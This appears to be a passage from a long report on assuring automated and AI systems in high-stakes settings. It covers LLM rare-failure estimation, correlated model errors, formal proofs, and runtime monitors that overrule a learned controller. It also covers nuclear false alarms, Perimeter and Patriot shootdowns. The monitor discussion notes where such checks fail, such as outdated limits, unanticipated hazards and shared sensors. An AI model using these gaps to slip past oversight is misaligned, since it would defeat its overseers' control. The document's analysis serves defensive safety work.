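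When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their tests of the worst request, the method was too optimistic in about a third of cases, which is less often than the simpler method they compared it with but still a concern for safety. They never forecast for more than a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled. They also drew both sets of requests from the same source, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be if users or attackers started asking for different things.

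Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often rare failures occur by deliberately making them more common. Their main example is a small model given extra training to write secure code for comparing two passwords. The method reverses the effect of that training and continues in the same direction, past the model's original state, until insecure code appears often enough to count. It then uses those results to estimate the rate in the model as trained. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing. The method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 checked answers, where direct testing might need hundreds of thousands.

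Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead spend more of their trials on unfinished answers that look likely to go wrong. All three methods need a precise definition of the failure before testing starts, and preferably a program that can recognise it. They therefore suit insecure code or a forbidden command to a breaker much better than a misleading summary of an ambiguous missile track. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is still about 300 times higher than the 1 in 30 million allowed in the nuclear example.

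### Backups that fail together

Because it is difficult to show by testing that one program fails so rarely, engineers often combine two less reliable ones. If each program fails 1 time in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1 time in 100 million. A developer could support the 1 in 10,000 figure with 30,000 trials of each program, then multiply the two rates to get the combined rate.

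Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad sensor. If *β* is the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.00001 + 0.0000000081 ≈ 1 in 100,000.

The shared failures account for nearly all of this, and they make the pair fail a thousand times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. Even if only one failure in a thousand were shared, the pair would fail about 1 time in 9 million instead of 1 in 100 million.

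Physical separation gives engineers a good reason to treat some hardware failures as independent. For software, the hope was that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions of a program written by students at two American universities. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version processed a million inputs, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with fewer than 180 if the failures had been independent.

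Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed its conclusion. The students' programs could fail together even without copying, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and every version fails on 1 per cent of these and on none of the rest, each version fails 1 time in 10,000 overall. Two versions fail together on 1 in 10,000 of the hard inputs, or 1 in a million of all inputs, which is a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates. In missile warning, a hard input might be an unusual space launch during a crisis.

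Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that separate versions still improve reliability to some degree, but it is hard to know by how much. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, so an engineer might assume independence and calculate that a voting system of three versions fails about 3 times in 100 million hours, when the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

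Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less effective as backups for each other, although each makes fewer mistakes.

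The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. The redundancy calculation needs a different figure, which is how often both are wrong. The 60 per cent figure matters most for voting, because models that make the same mistake can outvote one that is right. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

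Forecasts about the world are a little closer to what an intelligence agency does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If *k* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

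*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1. A government that bought models from three suppliers would get much less protection than the three contracts suggest. Giving one model radar data and another infrared data would probably do more, since at least the evidence would differ. A person can also serve as the other channel, if that person has some way of noticing what the software got wrong.

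### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a given range, including the ones nobody thought to test. In formal verification of ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do and prove that the code does it. A neural network has no readable code, but its calculation is still ordinary arithmetic. Each artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and, in a common design, passes on the total if it is positive and zero if not. For any given combination of neurons passing on their totals, the whole network reduces to a simple formula, but *n* neurons have up to 2^*n* such combinations to consider.

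The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers tried replacing a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each neuron can be active or inactive, so a network has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a method called Reluplex, which avoids checking most of them. They proved, for instance, that within stated ranges most of the networks would never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs for which a network's output broke a required rule.

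These proofs covered single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of turns, each of which changes the next inputs. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran checked the networks together with a model of the moving aircraft. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that only flew straight, and still found situations that ended in a collision. Someone who had read only the earlier proofs could easily have overestimated the system's safety.

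Researchers have since verified much larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of internal numbers, but they usually prove only limited claims, such as that tiny changes to a particular picture will not change the answer. This is partly because the networks are large and partly because stronger claims are hard to state mathematically. To prove that a classifier recognises every missile launch, someone would first have to write a formula that separates launches from everything else, and an engineer with that formula would hardly need a trained classifier. A proof about small disturbances to recorded launches would still be useful against sensor noise, but it would not cover a kind of launch missing from the recordings. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of internal numbers or more, and nobody appears to have published a proof that one of them always gives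 safe advice, or a formula that defines safe advice.

Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Bridge builders allow for such errors by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no obvious equivalent of this safety margin. Proof tools had improved by 2011, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

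The most ambitious attempt to extend proof to AI in the physical world was probably Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, that the 2024 original aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work. Under the original plan, an AI system would supply each solution with a proof that the solution met stated safety limits in a mathematical model of the world. A much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Power grids are one kind of system that could have benefited.

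The programme has since changed course. ARIA (2025) cancelled a competition for a team that would have developed specialised AI for this work. The programme's director at the time said that recent models had improved so quickly that they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities without public money. ARIA put more effort into the tools for writing models and checking proofs. Under a new director, the programme is moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware work correctly.

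This aim is more limited but probably more achievable, because code and chips already have exact descriptions and engineers can avoid much of the problem of modelling the outside world. If the projects succeed, a utility could get proven software for its relays and firewalls more cheaply. Their success could also help with the small programs that keep a learned model within limits, but it would not show that the model makes good decisions about the grid.

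### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

In runtime assurance, engineers put a simple, verified monitor between the learned model and the equipment, along with a simple backup controller. The model runs the system as long as the monitor can confirm that the backup could still prevent an accident, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the model itself.

Suppose a trained program controls the pumps that fill a water tank, which overflows at 10 metres. The pumps can raise the level by at most 0.5 metres a minute, the inlet valve takes two minutes to close, the monitor checks every 12 seconds (0.2 minutes), and the level sensor may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The highest reading at which the monitor can safely leave the program in control is

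10 − 0.5 × (2 + 0.2) − 0.1 = 8.8 metres.

The system then repeats the same cycle:

1. The trained program reads the sensors and proposes a pump speed.
2. The monitor compares the water level with 8.8 metres.
3. Below that level, the monitor passes the command to the pumps.
4. At or above it, the monitor blocks the command and the backup starts closing the valve.
5. Once the level has dropped well below the limit, say to 8 metres, the monitor lets the trained program take over again.

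The gap between 8 and 8.8 metres stops control from switching back and forth every few seconds. If the monitor and backup work and the figures are right, the tank will not overflow, whatever the trained program commands. Engineers can test and prove a few lines of arithmetic far more thoroughly than a neural network. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini recommended building safety monitors that were as independent as possible of the main controls.

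However, the figures may become outdated. If the waterworks installs a stronger pump that raises the level by 0.8 metres a minute, the tank could overflow before the valve closes, even though the monitor works as designed. The monitor also prevents only the accident its designers had in mind. It would not detect a program that added too much chlorine or let the tank run dry. If the designers choose a very cautious limit, the backup may run the plant so often that the trained program brings little benefit.

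A monitor may also be simple enough to contain no faults, a case Littlewood and Strigini mention in their 2011 article, citing work by Littlewood and John Rushby. A fault-free monitor cannot fail on the inputs that are hard for the other channel, which removes the usual problem of shared difficulty. If the trained program makes a dangerous error 1 time in 1,000, and the chance that the monitor contains any relevant fault is 1 in 1,000, then both fail together at most 1 time in a million. But the second figure is a judgement about the quality of a proof, and most of the records that would support it are missing. The result also doesn't help if both channels rely on the same broken sensor.

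The method works best where a few measurements define the danger and a safe state is easy to reach, as with the tank. A grid is harder because the backup has to keep the power on. In nuclear command, a monitor could block any launch message that lacked a valid code, much as the stronglinks in a warhead block any signal with the wrong pattern. But the monitor would let through a message with a valid code even if the president had sent it because of a false warning.

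## The record of nuclear false alarms and automatic retaliation

Since at least 1960, missile-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. In every publicly known case, someone rejected the report before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. Declassified American records only partly support the conclusion of many writers on AI that human judgement saved the world, because data from other sensors exposed some of the errors and people had caused several of them.

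### How often the alarm sounded

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, gives the best public counts of false alarms. At the time, officers handled a possible attack through three levels of conference call. A missile display conference connected the duty officers at four command posts, including NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If an attack seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

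| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Some of the 3,703 routine conferences followed a harmless source of heat, but staff called others only because they had moved or adjusted a sensor, so not all of them were false alarms. The 147 possible threats, about eight a month, are a better measure of how often officers had to ask whether an attack had begun. Computer and communication faults also produced false data, perhaps two or three times a year by NORAD's estimate, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

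Four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months is a rate close to the three convincing alarms a year assumed in the earlier worked example. The first came after a radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit on 3 October 1979. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

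The third conference, on 15 March 1980, followed a real missile launch. Soviet forces had fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as an exercise, and one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The other two conferences followed the best-documented false alarms of the Cold War.

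### The Moon and the test data

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, compared with 0.03 seconds for one from a missile 4,500 kilometres away. The equipment probably matched each late echo to a more recent pulse, which made the Moon appear close.

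The radar station corrected its report before NORAD had told the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which includes a declassified history of the warning system, describes the correction as quick but does not say how long it took. The computer had reportedly rated the attack as 99.9 per cent certain. Such a figure can be based only on the explanations the programmers considered, which apparently did not include the Moon.

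In November 1979, a software test at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado caused a false alarm. Staff were testing the software with a simulated world war that was meant to run on an offline backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. Some of the simulated attack appeared on the live display instead, and the computers automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

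*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards a report by Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, on the false alarm of 9 November 1979. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies within a minute, because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

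In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews did go on higher alert and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had access to the military's reports, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

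Newspapers blamed the false alarm on someone loading the wrong training tape, and that account is still repeated. But NORAD's commander wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both, and nobody managed to reproduce the failure. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request had failed for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

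Brown's account also weakens Lin's claim that the tape would have misled an AI system combining the sensor signals. The tape would have misled a system that took its data from NORAD's computers, but one that read the direct lines from the satellites and radars would have found no launches. For this kind of error, where the AI gets its data may matter more than how well it reasons.

### A chip worth 46 cents

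NORAD's computers constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The message had the same layout as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in the equipment that assembled these messages, and some of the zeros became twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his instructions required for any indication of an attack. SAC's screens then cleared and showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines.

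Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and each command post was shown a different attack. The formal response took longer. Budura's NORAD timeline, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), puts the end of the threat assessment conference roughly half an hour after the first false display. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for hours.

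Three days later, NORAD's engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. They succeeded, but SAC and the Pentagon were still receiving the messages, so the bomber crews had to start their engines again. GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, states that the alarm stayed below that level.

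The repairs show that NORAD's outgoing messages had been checked very little. NORAD added a display because it had not been able to see what it was sending to the other command posts. It also changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and added software to compare what went into each message with what came out. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warnings had to be compared with the direct sensor data before the crews were alerted.

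The most famous story about these alarms may date from June 1980 rather than November 1979. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the calls to November, but Kimball (2019) puts them on 3 June. The hour and the figure of 2,200 both fit June better, since the broken chip was turning zeros into twos.

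### Five missiles and a research rocket

The two best-known alarms in Moscow are much less well documented. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds produced a signal like a rocket engine's.

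According to Chatham House, Petrov doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. In interviews after the Cold War, he said he told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false, although he was only about half sure. Ground radars did not confirm the attack, but they could not have detected missiles until later in their flight. Most of this account comes from Petrov, many years afterwards.

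In January 1995, Russian radar detected a real rocket off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its ascent resembled that of a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated, as Ramirez notes in a blog post on AI and nuclear stability. By most accounts, officers followed the rocket for several minutes until it was clearly heading away from Russia. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase. He had political reasons to look decisive, so it is hard to tell how close he thought he was to a decision.

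### What exposed the errors

| Alarm | Where the error began | What contradicted it | How much depended on individual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland, 1960 | A radar system not prepared for the Moon | The radar station's own correction | Probably a lot |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data on the live display | Direct data from satellites and radars | Little |
| NORAD, 1980 | A failed chip and a poorly designed message | The same, and displays that disagreed | Little |
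| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | A new satellite system | The small number of missiles; later, radar | A lot |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A notice that did not arrive | The rocket's path | Some, mainly in waiting |

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people compared two sources of data and saw that they disagreed. That took calm and training, but a simple program could have made the same comparison. These alarms are therefore good evidence for the value of independent sensors and direct communication lines, but rather weak evidence that a person must do the checking. Human judgement mattered more in 1960 and 1983, when the first report came from one kind of sensor and the designers had not anticipated the cause.

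People have also caused many false alarms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases on consecutive days, four months after the November 1979 alarm. On 5 March 1980, a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test, which sent out test data as a real warning. A second memo in the same file attributes the error to a wrong order from staff in the United States. Everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test and a general was supervising it, so they recognised the error at once. GAO concluded that the failures of 1979 and 1980 came from procedural mistakes and too few software checks on outgoing warnings.

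Officials were pleased with how the system performed. Brown told Carter that it had corrected its errors before they could spread, and Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. An opinion article in Warrior Maven cites the senators' report to argue that talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated, because nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

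Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the officials were too confident. According to the National Security Archive, he argues that the alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations with Moscow had been more tense. For example, if the chip had failed during the exercise of 15 March 1980, officers would have seen a large attack on their screens while satellites were detecting real launches. A closer look would still have shown four missiles instead of 200, but officers could no longer have said that the sensors were detecting nothing.

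Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data of 3 June, and asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began with false signals. An enemy might send such signals on purpose. People who had just dismissed several false warnings would probably be slower to believe the next one, which is appropriate if a faulty chip is causing the warnings but dangerous during an attack.

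The Soviet Union was also watching American alerts, and its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether American alert measures could set off a Soviet alarm, an unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The cross-checks that American officers used to confirm that no missiles were coming did not explain to Soviet officers why American bombers had started their engines.

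### If Petrov had reported an attack

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, uses the false alarms to argue that nuclear deterrence needs people who sometimes depart from their instructions. His article appeared in the April–May 2026 issue of IISS's *Survival*, and RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report, summarises it at length. Orlando draws on the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling for the view that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which involve people. He grants that an automatic "dead hand" would make retaliation more certain, but he thinks a purely rational approach to deterrence leads to catastrophe and that common sense has saved the world when the instructions were wrong.

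Petrov is Orlando's strongest example. By Orlando's account, standard procedure required Petrov to report the apparent launch to his superiors, who would almost certainly have ordered a retaliatory strike, given the tension at the time. A few weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

The claim that a strike would almost certainly have followed is hard to support. Petrov could not launch anything. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to the political leadership, who could also have asked why the United States would attack with only five missiles. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, and five American Minutemen, with at most three warheads each, could have destroyed very few of them. Soviet leaders could also have waited for the radars, which would have detected no missiles.

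But they might not have waited. A handful of warheads could not destroy the Soviet arsenal but might kill the leadership in Moscow, which Soviet planners feared. The later checks were also not independent of Petrov's, because a general who heard that the duty officer had confirmed an attack would have been more inclined to believe it than one who looked at the raw data first.

Suppose Petrov's superiors had a 1 in 2 chance of passing on a confirmed report, the leaders had a 1 in 10 chance of acting before the radar could contradict it, and their action had a 1 in 10 chance of being a launch. The chance of war would then have been 1 in 200. These figures are guesses, and nobody has better ones, but they show how Petrov's decision could have prevented a very serious risk even if Orlando is wrong about "almost certainly".

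It is also unclear how far Petrov departed from his instructions. According to the summary of Orlando's article, he took no action, but by his own account he reported a false alarm. American procedure routinely allowed for doubt about a warning by requiring NORAD to state, in each conference, how confident it was that the system was working and that an attack was under way. On 3 June 1980, officers could therefore reject the warning without departing from procedure.

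Petrov's case is therefore the only one of the five that clearly supports departing from procedure. The Greenland station corrected its own report, which was presumably part of its job. A government cannot order its officers to disobey only when the machine is wrong, and officers who are free to ignore false alarms could also ignore a real one. But it can let them report doubt without punishment and give them a separate source of data. Orlando's argument is more persuasive as a case for procedures that leave room for doubt than for relying on someone to break them.

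Five incidents are too few to show how often people make the right decision, and some alarms stayed secret for decades. A third American alarm in the spring of 1980, on 28 May, became public only in 2012. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote privately in 1979 that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, said that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not cause alerts.

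The record also includes no false alarm that led to war. Every known crew made the right decision, so historians cannot compare Petrov's training, equipment and instructions with those of officers who believed a false alarm and whose mistake led to a launch. Without that comparison, they cannot tell which of the crews' habits prevented one.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, its dead hand, because its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them and destroy the central command posts before they could respond. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic, relying largely on a 2009 book by the journalist David Hoffman. Published accounts describe roughly this sequence:

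1. The leadership switches the system on, probably only in a crisis.
2. The system checks whether it has lost contact with the political and military leaders.
3. Sensors check whether nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
4. If both conditions hold, a small crew in a deep bunker can launch the command rockets.
5. Transmitters on the command rockets send launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

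The command rockets replace communication lines that the attack may have cut. Most of the automation comes before and after the crew's decision. Beforehand, the machinery determines whether the conditions are met. Once the crew has launched the command rockets, the order can reach the missiles without passing through the usual chain of command.

None of the five false alarms would have met these conditions, because there were no nuclear explosions. The American dead-hand proposal would have been more vulnerable to false warnings, because it would have acted on a detected attack. Perimeter may even have made a false warning less dangerous, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate after his death would have had less reason to launch early because of a satellite report.

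It could still fail if a nuclear accident, or a single explosion of unclear origin, coincided with a breakdown in communications. The crew would then have to decide with no superior to telephone, and perhaps no information except what the system gave them. Petrov, by contrast, could expect the radars to confirm or rule out an attack within minutes. Blair was uneasy that the system relied on so few people and so much automation to issue launch orders.

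Accounts of the crew's role differ. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as passing launch authority to a lower-level official when the leaders cannot be reached. If McGuire is right that the leaders automated the system because they distrusted their own people, it is odd that the designers left the last step to a crew who might refuse. One explanation is that the leaders then needed to trust only a few carefully chosen officers instead of every crew in the chain. The public sources don't establish whether those officers were free to refuse or had orders to launch once the conditions were met.

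There is even less agreement about the system's current status. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that Perimeter may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and that only declassification by Russia could show how it had developed. A few months earlier, the commander of Russia's missile forces had told a Russian newspaper that it was still in operation. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because the system can deter an enemy only if the enemy believes in it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the present version, if there is one, still has a crew.

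## The record of automation in air defence, power grids and data centres

None of the known nuclear false alarms led to a launch, so they provide little evidence of what happens when people act on an automatic system's mistake. This has happened in air defence and power grids, and investigators have reconstructed some of the cases almost minute by minute. A more encouraging case comes from Google's data centres, where a machine-learning program took direct control of industrial equipment.

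### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is an American air defence system in which a radar finds targets, a computer classifies them and launchers fire interceptors. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was deployed to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

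Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Data from other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth was probably a success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews held fire against six more missiles because of where they were going to land.

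The targets were fairly easy because they were slower than the Scuds Iraq fired in 1991 and did not break up in flight. Victoria Samson, an analyst quoted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), pointed out that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. Early claims about Patriot also deserve some suspicion. During the 1991 war, President George H. W. Bush said it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, but GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The 2003 figures are more credible because they rely on other sensors, although the full report is secret.

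Patriot missiles also destroyed two friendly aircraft. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence published the inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many types in the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in accordance with their rules.

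The crew made the decision to fire, but nearly everything they knew came from the computer, and other information might have stopped them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although if the Tornado's IFF equipment had no power, it might not have answered in that mode either. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, which is sensible against a real anti-radiation missile.

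After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how they left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, a battalion's computers falsely detected a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a possible shot, but because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

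Under the standby rule, the computer could not launch until a person acted, but an order to prepare was in effect an order to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), military investigators concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Ding (2024), who studied software's part in several military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. The operators were therefore probably all misled by the same error, so their agreement was weak evidence that the target was a missile.

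Between these two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts this incident among 3 cases of friendly fire in 12 engagements. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 2 cases in 11 American engagements, or 18 per cent. This is a better measure of Patriot's errors, because Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident.

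The error rate is far lower when measured against the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were about 60 Patriot units, so the Defense Science Board estimated that the units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, only one observation in a million led to a fatal shootdown. But friendly flights outnumbered the nine Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even this error rate produced nearly a fifth of the engagements. This is an actual case of the base-rate problem described in the earlier missile-warning example.

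### Who should have caught the error

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but identified three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot had weak links to other air defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

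Giving operators more control helps only if they have time to use it and other information to check the computer against. Ding doubts that experienced crews would have done much better with a minute to decide and so little information. He puts more blame on the Pentagon's process for buying software, in which designers fix the requirements at the start and crews don't try the product until it is too late to change much. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the manufacturer had not fixed the problem and the Army had not included it in training.

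Hawley also traces the accidents to old design decisions. Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A false engagement mattered less for Safeguard because it would have fired only in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, and the Army's first instructions told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed this guidance after the mode seemed to succeed in 1991, then reduced training and put less experienced people in the crews. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found some skills needed to track all aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

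Ding and Hawley are probably both right. A better-trained crew might have questioned the computer more often, but they would still have needed working radios and IFF to find out whether it was wrong.

People can also misjudge a target when the computer is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to work this out from successive readings. Ding interviewed an engineer who had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator during development.

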